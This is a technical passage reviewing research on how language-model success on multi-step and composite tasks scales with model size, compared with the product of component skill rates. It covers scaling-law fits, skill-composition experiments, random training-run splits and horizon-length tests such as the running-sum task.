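To test the role of data, Krajewski and colleagues trained models at 44 budgets on C4, a collection of web text. These models stayed near chance on code and mathematics. Only eight benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance, and the simple law fitted those eight well. An exponent for GSM8K therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the task, and it can be fairly compared with the exponent of an easier task only when both come from the same recipe.

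The Pythia study also shows how unstable exponents can be. Schaeffer and colleagues used eight checkpoints at each model size and tested them on 128 problems from GSM8K. They fitted their law to the checkpoints trained with the least compute, predicted the one trained with the most, and repeated this as they added higher-compute checkpoints to the fit. The estimated exponent stabilized only when the fit included runs within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With one or a hundred attempts per problem, the error in -log P then levelled off at around 10%. With 10,000 attempts, reliable forecasts needed runs within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. An exponent that changes as larger models join the fit may therefore reflect a poor early estimate rather than a change in how fast the models improve.

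Schaeffer and colleagues found a much more stable predictor in the probability that a model would write exactly the correct solution supplied with each problem. They fitted the negative log pass rate as a constant plus a power of the negative log of the average probability, and the coefficients stayed steady across about five orders of magnitude of computation. Forecasts from this fit were no better overall than those from computation alone. But like the losses that helped the PassUntil forecasts, a solution's probability can be measured even when a model never solves the problem, so it can provide evidence about the part of the curve that Apple's cutoff removed.

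Repeated attempts had similar effects on the two ladders. On HumanEval, Krajewski and colleagues found that F fell as the number of attempts grew, and fell faster for models trained with more computation. This implies that F also falls faster with computation when models get more attempts, as Schaeffer and colleagues found on GSM8K. The Apple formula for repeated attempts makes F linear in log C for any fixed number of attempts, although independent retries should make it curve. The formula still predicted results for unseen combinations of computation and attempts to within 2.8 points on average. Therefore, either the curvature must be small over that range, or the formula's adjustable slopes must compensate for most of it.

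### Tasks that follow no simple law

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a much less orderly picture. They re-examined published results on 46 tasks, including parts of BIG-Bench, and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28, or 61%, into five groups:

- Inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models improve at predicting text.
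- Nonmonotonic scaling, where performance changes direction.
- Noisy scaling, where performance improves but the results scatter widely.
- Trendless scaling, where performance shows no clear relationship with scale.
- Breakthrough scaling, where performance rises along a curve such as a sigmoid, which is hard to extrapolate from its early part.

The figure of 61% does not mean that most tasks break the task scaling law, because Lourie and colleagues tested a different relationship. Their horizontal axis shows loss on a validation text instead of model size or computation. They call a task predictable if its score is close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

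score = a exp(c × loss) + b

When c is negative, this formula is closely related to the task scaling law. If the loss equals a constant plus kN^-α, the exponential becomes a constant times exp(-|c|kN^-α), and b can represent the score from guessing. The task then has the same exponent, α, as the loss. A task with a larger exponent would fail the test even if it followed its own scaling law exactly.

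Suppose the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.15 in computation, as it did for one series of PassUntil models, and a task has GSM8K's exponent of 0.37. The negative log success rate is then roughly proportional to the reducible loss raised to the power 2.5. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, halving its reducible loss raises the success rate to 44%, and halving it again raises it to 87%. On a task with the same exponent as the loss, the success rate would reach only 10% and then 32%. The steeper task's success rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against loss, which looks like a breakthrough, but F plotted against log C is a straight line.

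The breakthrough group may therefore include tasks that start improving late, tasks that follow a steeper scaling law and tasks whose improvement really accelerates. Plotting performance against loss cannot distinguish them. The task scaling law never predicts a fall in performance, so tasks in the inverse and nonmonotonic groups do depart from it, unless the fall is noise or comes from how the models were tested.

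Test conditions have a large effect on whether a trend appears. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appear in DataDecide, a public collection of small models trained on many datasets. On CommonsenseQA, performance was nonmonotonic in one set of results and followed a clean trend in the other. The nonmonotonic results came from a version of the test with fewer answer choices, and the models also differed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, and a wider range revealed one. The lack of a trend can therefore result from the choice of models as well as from the task.

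The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between models. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama collection appeared to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. Krajewski and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting scores against computation instead of loss. They also found that predicting loss from computation and then scores from loss gave average errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for predicting scores directly from computation. They attribute the difference to errors that compound from one stage to the next.

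Multiple-choice scoring is another source of irregularity. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score weakened the relationship with scale, mainly because scoring compares the right answer with a few specific wrong ones. If the probability of the right option doubles while that of one wrong option triples, the model can go from right to wrong. The task scaling law is derived from the probability of the correct answer alone, so it does not cover this case. Benchmarks with free-form answers, such as GSM8K, are better tests of super-scaling.

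The Apple and Lourie studies thus disagree less than their titles suggest. Apple used one recipe, corrected most multiple-choice scores for guessing and fitted only runs clearly above chance. A task on which every model guessed would therefore have been left out of the fit instead of counting as a failure. Lourie and colleagues counted such tasks and used loss as their measure of progress. The Apple result supports forecasting a task once models score clearly above chance on it. The Lourie survey gives reason not to assume in advance that they will.

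### Curves learned from data

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, respond to this variety by predicting scores without a fixed formula. (This Hu co-wrote the Lourie survey, not the PassUntil paper.) They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 DataDecide training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes a model's scores over the first 20% of its training and the probabilities the model assigns to individual words of a validation text, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve fitted to each task as a function of loss.

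The researchers gave the logistic curve an advantage by supplying the true future loss, but it had to use the same coefficients for every model, whereas NeuNeu could adapt to the early scores of the run it was forecasting. About 90% of the reduction in error came from replacing the logistic curve with a network given only those scores, and adding the word probabilities accounted for the rest. NeuNeu's advantage is therefore evidence against a single loss-to-score curve for every model, but not against a smooth scaling law within one model family.

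On the easier ARC test, the logistic curve predicted too high a score for a model with 150 million parameters and too low a score for one with 1 billion, even though it used each model's loss as input. The average error on this task was 6.5 points for a broken law based on loss, 5.0 for the logistic curve and 1.9 for NeuNeu. Adding a break to a curve does not help much if the score also depends on something other than the variable on the horizontal axis.

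NeuNeu makes its forecasts within a single training run, where the parameter count stays fixed while the number of tokens grows. Super-scaling in model size concerns the final scores of models of different sizes, and a curve can bend as tokens increase without bending as model size increases, or the reverse. Hu, Pan and colleagues also tested only classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers, and they note that tasks with written answers may scale differently.

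## Experiments on tasks built from known skills

Researchers who build a task from known skills can test each skill separately and check whether the product of the success rates explains the score on the whole task. This can't be done with a benchmark such as GSM8K, which comes with no list of the skills it requires. If success on the composite task follows the product, any acceleration must already be present in one of the skills, but if it grows faster than the product, the model must also be getting better at combining them. Most of these experiments, however, follow a model through training or vary its data, and few compare models of different sizes.

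### Jumps during training

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image-generating diffusion models to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered only some of the eight combinations, and the researchers then asked the models to draw the others. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differs in two properties from the nearest training combination.

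Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that an image had the right shape, colour and size, and the composite score was the product of the three. For the small blue triangle, this score rose suddenly around the 40th pass through the training data, while the sum of the three probabilities rose smoothly. The researchers defined the composite score as a product, so its agreement with the product law is not evidence for that law.

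The separate curves show that the models drew rough shapes and sizes within the first few passes and learned colour last, so most of the composite's jump came from colour. But by about the 20th pass, the models could already draw in blue when the rest of the image was closer to the training data. If we had tested colour on those easier images, the product of the separate skill scores would have predicted success on the small blue triangle at the 30th pass, when the models still failed. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, the order of learning was only partly the same.

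Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden rise with a toy model. Suppose a network has probability p of acquiring each ability at each time step, never forgets one, and needs n of them. The probability that it has them all after t steps is

P = (1 - (1 - p)^t)^n

With p at 1%, the network has a 50% chance of having one ability after 69 steps, three after 157 and ten after 269. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities, but the chance of having them all rises more sharply. Going from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes 22 times as much training time for one ability and 2.9 times as much for ten.

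Under the task scaling law, adding equal steps delays the rise without making it steeper. The rise does get steeper here because F for a single ability already curves downward when plotted against the logarithm of time, so adding requirements moves the rise to a later, steeper part of the curve. The composite still equals the product of its parts at every moment.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, as it learned an artificial language. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes, with rules about which entities can have which properties, so a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The model learned to write valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words. It saw fresh text at every step, so training time measures the amount of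 data as well.

The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success at matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to perfect. Soon afterwards, its unscrambling scores rose suddenly, whether answers had to match exactly or earned credit for each word. Later, it began to learn which descriptions fit which entities.

The researchers explain this last phase using percolation, the study of how scattered links form a connected whole. In their graph, each entity and each property in a class is a dot, and a link joins two dots when the training text has paired them. With few links, the dots form many small clusters. Once the number of links passes roughly the square root of the number of possible pairs, one cluster spreads through much of the graph. A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, so this takes only about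 400 links. The model can then infer that a lawyer walks, without having read it, because lawyers share other properties with people who do. In the experiment, accuracy on descriptions reached 30% to 35%, although memorised pairs could account for at most 20%.

The theory predicts that the onset time grows as the square root of the number of properties. The curves for the component skill, matching descriptions to entities, lined up when the researchers rescaled time by this square root. The curves for the composite task, unscrambling, lined up only when time was rescaled by the number of properties to the power of 1.5. Quadrupling the number of properties therefore doubles the onset time for the component skill and multiplies it by 8 for the composite task. Doubling the number of entities raised the composite task's exponent to nearly 2 but left the component skill's at 0.5.

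Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. If performance on unscrambling were a product of the measured parts, the two delays would have changed roughly together. Unscrambling must therefore depend on something that the tests of grammar and word matching do not capture, and that makes it slower to appear than its parts.

These jumps occur over training time, but they can look like jumps over model size in a model ladder where larger models train on more data. Each model in the PassUntil experiments trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If a skill appeared after 20 billion tokens whatever the model's size, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters would lack it and larger ones would have it, so F would bend sharply against log N. The amount of data would cause this bend, which would vanish if every model trained on the same number of tokens.

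### Skills that switch on in order

The network in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* takes a string of 32 bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The task has five versions, or skills, each with its own three bits, and some are much more common in the training data than others. The researchers calibrated their formulas on networks with a single skill, then predicted when all five skills would appear as training time, the number of examples and the width of the network varied.

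A skill takes about 800 examples to learn and about four hidden units to represent. In the formula, units go to the most common skill first, so the k-th most common skill begins to appear at a width of 4(k - 1) units and is complete at 4k. Rarer skills therefore appear more abruptly when width is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The second skill develops as the width doubles from 4 to 8 units, while a tenth skill would develop between 36 and 40, an increase of 11%.

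The study has no composite task. If one required the ten most common skills, the formula would predict no success up to 36 units and complete success by 40. Success would accelerate extremely sharply with model size, but the product of the skills' success rates would fully explain this, because the tenth skill alone would show the same jump. Real networks were less orderly and sometimes gave units to a rarer skill before a common one, so results at a given width varied considerably between runs. The researchers also say that their model cannot capture complicated interactions between skills, and any departure from the product would have to come from those interactions.

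### How many skills a model can combine

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derive the effect of scale on combinations of skills without modelling how networks learn. Their argument has four premises:

1. Understanding a passage of text takes k skills, and each passage draws its k skills independently at random from a long list.
2. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a passage. One of their examples is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows who feared violence, but a model without the relevant skill may split its probability evenly between the two groups.
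3. A model's average loss on these questions stays close to its reducible loss in predicting ordinary text.
4. The reducible loss follows a scaling law, and roughly halves when parameters and training data both grow tenfold.

If the average loss on a passage is δ, then the model makes a serious mistake on at most a fraction θ = 2δ of passages. In principle, those mistakes could all involve the same few skills. Arora and Goyal prove that the random assignment of skills rules this out. Whichever passages the model fails on, at least a fraction 1 - α of skills have no more than βθ of their passages among the failures, provided that

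H(θ) + kθ [H(αβ) - αβ log(1/α) - (1 - αβ) log(1/(1 - α))] < 0

where H(x) = -x log x - (1 - x) log(1 - x). The proof counts all the ways in which failures could pile up on a fraction α of the skills, and shows that a random assignment almost certainly avoids every one of them. If each passage takes eight skills and the model fails on 10% of passages, for example, at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of 31% or less. Halving the number of failed passages lowers that limit to 17%.

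To extend the result to combinations of skills, they join passages at random in groups of k' and count a group as a failure if the model fails on any part of it. At most a fraction k'θ of the groups fail. Each group contains k random sets of k' skills, so the same theorem applies to sets of skills, with k'θ in place of θ. If scaling up divides the loss by k', the guarantee for sets of k' skills matches the earlier guarantee for single skills. A model therefore reaches the same standard on pairs of skills after one tenfold increase in parameters and data, on sets of four after two, and on sets of eight after three. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 ways to choose eight in order, so the model cannot have seen most of them in training.

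The theory predicts that success on a multi-step task improves no faster than the product of the success rates on its steps. Under the task scaling law with an exponent of 0.3, a chain with twice as many steps also needs a model ten times larger to reach the same success rate. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", though they describe their result as a lower bound that real models might exceed.

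Their guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it only limits how many skills or sets of skills can have failure rates far above average. The average itself is the same for single skills, pairs and larger sets if all combinations are equally common, since a failed passage counts against every skill it uses and every combination of those skills. The theorem also covers only sets that fit within one ordinary passage, so it does not establish how quickly models improve on tasks that need more skills than usual.

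### The Skill-Mix test

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the theory into a writing test. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 unusual topics, such as sewing and duelling. A model had to show k randomly chosen skills in at most k - 1 sentences on a random topic. It wrote three texts for each request, GPT-4 graded each text three times, and the researchers kept the best text.

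For each model they report how often its texts earned full marks and the average share of requested skills shown per text. A text's share counts as zero if the text was off topic, was too long or made no sense. If success on each skill is independent of success on the others, the rate of full marks should be close to the average share raised to the power of the number of skills requested. The table compares these two values for the two strongest OpenAI models of the time.

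| Skills requested | GPT-3.5: share of skills shown | Product | Actual full marks | GPT-4: share of skills shown | Product | Actual full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 53% | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| 3 | 59% | 21% | 20% | 88% | 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 54% | 9% | 8% | 88% | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 51% | 3% | 4% | 86% | 47% | 36% |
| 6 | not tested | | | 84% | 35% | 29% |

The product closely fits GPT-3.5's results but is somewhat too high for GPT-4 on larger sets. However, the share of skills shown falls as requests include more skills. If GPT-3.5 had shown the same share of skills on five-skill requests as it did on pairs, it would have earned full marks on 24% of them instead of 4%. Each skill is harder to show when more are requested, perhaps because the sentence limit forces them to overlap. The test starts at two skills, so it does not measure any skill on its own.

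Meta's LLaMA-2 chat models share a training set, so they can be compared across sizes. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters earned full marks on 5%, 22% and 28% of requests for two skills. The exponent falls from 1.1 between the two smaller models to 0.1 between the two larger ones, which is sub-scaling, although both estimates are imprecise with only 100 requests per model. On three skills, the scores were 0%, 5% and 2%, so the 13-billion-parameter model did better than the largest one, even though Yu and colleagues write that larger LLaMA-2 models did better at every number of skills and on every metric.

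If the doubling rule held, the largest model should do at least as well on four skills as the smallest does on two. With GPT-4 as the grader, the largest model scored 0% on four skills and the smallest scored 5% on two. With the largest LLaMA-2 model as the grader, the scores were 40% and 53%, but that grader was lenient and favoured models from its own family. The comparison is also not a fair test of the rule, which assumes that training data grows with the model and concerns understanding text, not writing it. Skill-Mix shows GPT-4 combining skills in ways that its training text almost certainly did not contain, but it provides little evidence about how fast that ability grows with scale.

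### Having the parts without the whole

If a composite task depends on its components, a model should usually learn the components first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracking nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones through up to a trillion tokens of training. One composite task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which combines a change of verb form with capitalisation. Composite tasks mostly crossed a fixed accuracy threshold after their components did. Models also crossed that threshold on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but the order was not similar when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score.

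A product of success rates implies this order. If a model gets each of two components right 80% of the time, the product is 64%, and the product does not reach 80% until both components are at about 89%. But a composite that improved much more slowly than the product would also come last, so the order alone does not test the product law. Multiplying the components' accuracy curves and comparing the result with the composite's curve would be a much stronger test. Liu, Sun and colleagues instead predicted each composite's curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model.

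Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that accuracy on a composite task fell far short of the product of the accuracies on its component skills. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, on invented biographies. The component skills were answering questions from facts learned in training and answering them from facts given in the prompt. The composite task required both, such as naming the occupation of a newspaper editor's business partner when only the prompt identifies the editor.

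The researchers trained the model on enough data to bring its accuracy on familiar types of question above 90%. If it could do both components at that level, multiplying the two accuracies would give at least 81% on composite questions. After training on the components alone, it correctly answered only 35% of familiar types of composite question. Training on composite questions raised this to 90%, but accuracy was only 18% on questions with a relation absent from the training questions.

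They then trained the models on the composite task with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This greatly improved the model that had already learned both components, including on questions with new relations. A model that had started with composite questions gained almost nothing, and models that lacked either component did not generalise well. A model therefore seems to have to learn how to combine the two skills, in addition to learning each one. The main experiments used one model size, so they do not show how this ability changes with scale.

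Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* by changing only the prompt. They gave 12 open models nine tasks that each combined two operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. Adding examples of the combined task to the prompt helped, but adding examples of the separate operations usually lowered accuracy. For one model with 13 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 7.5% as the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed just one of the two operations, apparently because they matched the question to whichever kind of example was most common.

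A model can also fit every fact it has seen and still be unable to combine them. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, analysed linear networks, which are simple enough to describe mathematically. These networks place each entity at a point in space and represent each relation as a step in a fixed direction. If relation z has the same effect as x followed by y, the network should learn that step z equals step x plus step y. With a single layer, the error in this rule after training time t is a sum of terms of the form

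a_i exp(-λ_i t/τ)

where λ_i measures how strongly the training facts constrain one pattern in the network, a_i is that pattern's initial contribution to the error, and τ sets the time scale. Rules that depend on strongly constrained patterns appear early. In 200 invented worlds with 16 rules each, at least 98.8% of the predicted learning times were within 25 passes through the data of the actual ones. Depth made the rules appear closer together. The slowest rule typically took 5.4 times as long as the fastest in one-layer networks, but only 1.2 times as long in three-layer networks.

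If the training facts don't determine a pattern, more training on the same facts cannot determine a rule that depends on it. In one experiment, two-layer networks had seen examples of all three relations, but no fact linked the third relation to the other two, and the networks answered only about 3% of the composite questions correctly. Adding one linking fact, with network size held fixed, raised this to 100% within 2,000 passes. As in percolation, a single link can make many inferences possible at once.

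Such shortfalls can be described by adding a factor for combining skills, so that -log P has one term for each component and another for putting them together. In the biography experiment, this factor was at most 43%, since the model scored 35% when the product of the parts was at least 81%. The factor works like another step in the chain, so it bends F towards super-scaling only if the factor itself accelerates. But a composite can outgrow the product of its parts without super-scaling. If the components have stopped improving and the combining factor follows the task scaling law, success on the composite keeps rising while the product stays constant.

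### Differences between training runs

Even when researchers vary model size, a jump can come from luck in individual training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran the counting and addition experiments that Berti and colleagues describe, in which some networks succeeded and others of the same size failed. For addition, they trained networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its data.

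The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually. The results still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and the average over all seeds follows the task scaling law, giving 4%, 20%, 45% and 67% at four model sizes. If we train one model of each size, there is a 63% chance that the results show a single jump from zero to 90%, and a 27% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. Most sets of four runs would therefore not show the scaling law, even though the average follows it exactly.

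The random split also affects how to test the product law. Suppose half the runs get each digit right 99% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average accuracy per digit is 54.5%, which would make a correct 40-digit answer practically impossible. But the good runs get the whole answer right 67% of the time, so the average over all runs is about 33%. The product has to be computed within each run before averaging, or the composite task will seem to do far better than its parts predict.

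Chance does not explain every failure. One-layer networks added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but never managed longer ones, however wide the networks were. When the researchers kept the width fixed and added layers, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues regard this as the minimum capacity for the skill, although most runs succeeded only at a much larger size. Training just one network at each size could therefore make the threshold seem much higher than it is.

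They found the same split in larger models. They reinitialised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models in 80 different ways, then trained them on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the models with 500 million parameters split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more, while those with 1.5 billion all scored around chance or better. The split mostly reflects whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, so it provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning.

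Random jumps also occur within a single run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten random seeds. Some abilities appeared sharply and at random times, when the model learned to attend to the parts of the text the task depends on. If larger models tend to reach this point sooner, the share of runs that have the ability by the end of training will grow gradually with size, even though each run that learns it does so suddenly.

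The PassUntil series had only one run at each size, so a lucky run could have exaggerated a bend in the results. Luck is a less likely explanation for the bend on Dates, because a switch between two groups of runs would produce one large jump, whereas success on Dates improved smoothly across the whole range.

### Which composites outgrew their parts

| Composite task | What the researchers varied | Comparison with the product of the parts |
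|---|---|---|
| Drawing unseen combinations of shape, colour and size | Training time and data | Equal by definition, but behind the product of skills tested on easier images |
| Unscrambling an artificial language | Training data and the number of properties | Later than the measured parts, by a growing factor |
| Showing several language skills in one text | Number of skills and model | Close to the product of rates within the same test, but below the product of rates on pairs |
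| Chains of simple word operations | Training time, in nine models | In the order that a product implies, but with no direct comparison |
| Questions that mix remembered and given facts | Training method | Far below the product until the model practised combining |
| Following two relations in a linear network | Training time, depth and facts | Far below the product until a linking fact settled the rule |
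| Adding numbers longer than those in training | Width, depth and random seed | No separate measurement of the parts |

None of these experiments shows success on a composite task rising faster with model size than the product of the success rates on its component skills. Arora and Goyal's theory also predicts only what that product would give, and the jumps in the parity model occur on single skills. When success on a composite task differs from the product, it is lower.

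Acceleration is still possible because of these shortfalls. If models learned to combine their skills quickly over some range of sizes, their success rate on the full task would catch up with the product and could rise faster than any component's over that range. Reinforcement learning and the linking fact both produced such a catch-up at a fixed model size. Testing whether scale alone can do so would require measuring the components and the full task at every size in a model ladder, with several runs at each.

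## Experiments that count correct steps

The simplest composite task to analyse repeats one basic skill many times. Researchers can set a target success rate and count how many steps a model completes before its chance of getting every step right drops below that rate.

### From step accuracy to length

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k steps with probability p^k. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for k gives the horizon length, H:

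H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a step accuracy p of 99% has a 50% chance (s = 50%) of completing a task of about 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing one of about 693. When p is close to 1, this length H is roughly 0.69/(1 - p), so a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

If the single step follows the task scaling law, then -ln(p) = cN^-α, and

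H = (-ln(s)/c) N^α

Taking logarithms gives

log H = log(-log s) - F

where F belongs to the single step. So log H is a constant minus F. If F is straight, length grows as a power of scale with the same exponent α, and super-scaling makes log H bend upward against log N. The choice of s only shifts the line. At a success rate of 80%, every model's horizon is 32% as long as at even odds.

In the invented family of six models, single-step accuracy rises from 50% to 98% in ever smaller increments, while the horizon at even odds doubles from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Both sequences follow from one law with an exponent of 0.5. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction, assuming that length keeps doubling and deriving the step accuracy this requires. Their result shows that length can grow exponentially while gains per step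 shrink, but not that it will. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a possible reason for such growth: if the error rate falls as a power of computation and computation grows exponentially over time, so does length. Exponential growth by date therefore does not imply super-scaling.

The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* originally argued that even if accuracy on short tasks rises only with the logarithm of computation, further scaling is worth the cost because success on k-step tasks improves exponentially. A commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that k-step success is x^k, where x is the accuracy per step, and that this is a polynomial in x, not an exponential. Nostalgebraist added that the longest feasible k at a fixed success rate does grow faster than linearly, in proportion to the magnitude of 1/log(x). The post's author agreed and corrected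 the final paragraph.

The original claim holds in one narrow sense. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 91% multiplies the success rate on a k-step task by (91/90)^k, which grows exponentially with k. The factor is about 1.1 for ten steps and 3 for a hundred. But the success rate on the hundred-step task only rises from 0.003% to 0.008%, so the large relative gain has little practical value.

The post's premise also makes the horizon grow at an accelerating rate. If step accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, gaining 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in computation, the horizon would go from 3.1 steps to 4.3, 6.6 and 13.5. The next tenfold increase would bring accuracy to 100% and make the horizon infinite. This does not happen under the task scaling law, because gains in accuracy shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

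### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. In the main experiment, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A run counted as a success at a given length only if the model had made no mistakes up to that point.

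The experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, using 100 runs each. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, and smaller models failed sooner. Smaller models also failed sooner when the models could reason first and had to add ten numbers per turn.

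Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because neither model family had more than four sizes, but they wrote that the improvements "do not seem diminishing". This description fits any of the three kinds of growth. If length H is a power of model size N, a plot of H against log N curves upward even when F is straight.

Some of the trend may also come from better formatting. The scoring counted badly formatted answers, about a tenth of all answers, as errors. Bad formatting was more common among smaller models, especially the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which often wrote out the sum where only the total belonged.

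*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a measured exponent from a different test. Across open-weight models, the number of reasoning steps a model could sustain grew roughly as N^0.16, where N is model size. At that rate, a model eight times larger manages 39% more steps, and doubling the number of steps requires a model 76 times larger. But a curve proportional to the square root of the network's width fits the results equally well, and both curves describe the data used to fit them.

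The running-sum results do not fit the simple horizon formula. A constant step accuracy of 99% would give the largest Qwen3 model a horizon of 69 turns, but its horizon of 15 turns or fewer implies an average step accuracy of at most 95.5%. Later steps must therefore be less reliable than the first. Testing only the first step would miss this. Also, 100 runs are too few to distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%, although the two imply very different horizons.

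Sinha and colleagues tested the operations separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models thus struggle to keep track of the total while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found a similar weakness in the same four Qwen3 sizes. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged a counter that the models updated at every step far more than it damaged the processing within each step.

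### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues separated two reasons a model might become less reliable: its context grows longer, or the context contains its own mistakes. They rewrote the history of the model's earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, but it fell less in larger models and stayed nearly perfect in those with over 200 billion parameters.

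Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the researchers put wrong totals into the history, and the drop grew with the share of wrong totals. They call this self-conditioning. A model trained to predict likely text may continue a history full of errors with more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect, and some were more susceptible.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation, or removing their earlier reasoning from the context may let them start each turn fresh. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to previous answers, which fits the second explanation. Hiding older turns also helped a Gemma3 model that answered directly.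 Reasoning alone may not be enough, though, since Gemma3 models told to think step by step still showed self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning cannot explain why the horizon is so short, because the horizon counts only flawless runs. A wrong total can mislead the model only after it has made its first mistake, and by then the run has already failed. The appendix to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* contains a simple formula that makes the distinction clear. If a step after a correct history fails with probability q, and each earlier failure adds to the risk of later ones with strength b, the failure rate at step t is approximately

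q(1 + b)^(t-1)

With q at 1% and b at 5%, the failure rate reaches 11% by step 50. But the chance of 50 flawless steps is 0.99^50, or 61%, whatever the value of b. The formula is only an illustration and was not fitted to data.

The chance of a flawless run depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given success so far. In these experiments, the hazard rate rose because models became less accurate as a run went on, even with a correct history. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where a model can fix its mistakes, because it makes recovery less likely.

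A rising hazard rate can depend on a model's training as well as its size. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes agents trained on four-step tasks until they made no errors. On longer tasks, their accuracy after the fourth step fell to 69% with eight steps and 50% with sixteen, even though the researchers restored a correct history before each action. Training on sixteen-step tasks raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 99.4%. If a developer trains larger models on longer tasks, the effect of the training could be mistaken for an effect of size.

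### How far leading models got

In 2025 Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers leading models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add more than six. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, added more than 100. Among the other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900.

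Newer generations have replaced the models tested here. These models also differ in training as well as size, so the results provide little evidence about scaling. A list of numbers can be added in parallel, so the counts may be higher than the number of consecutive steps.

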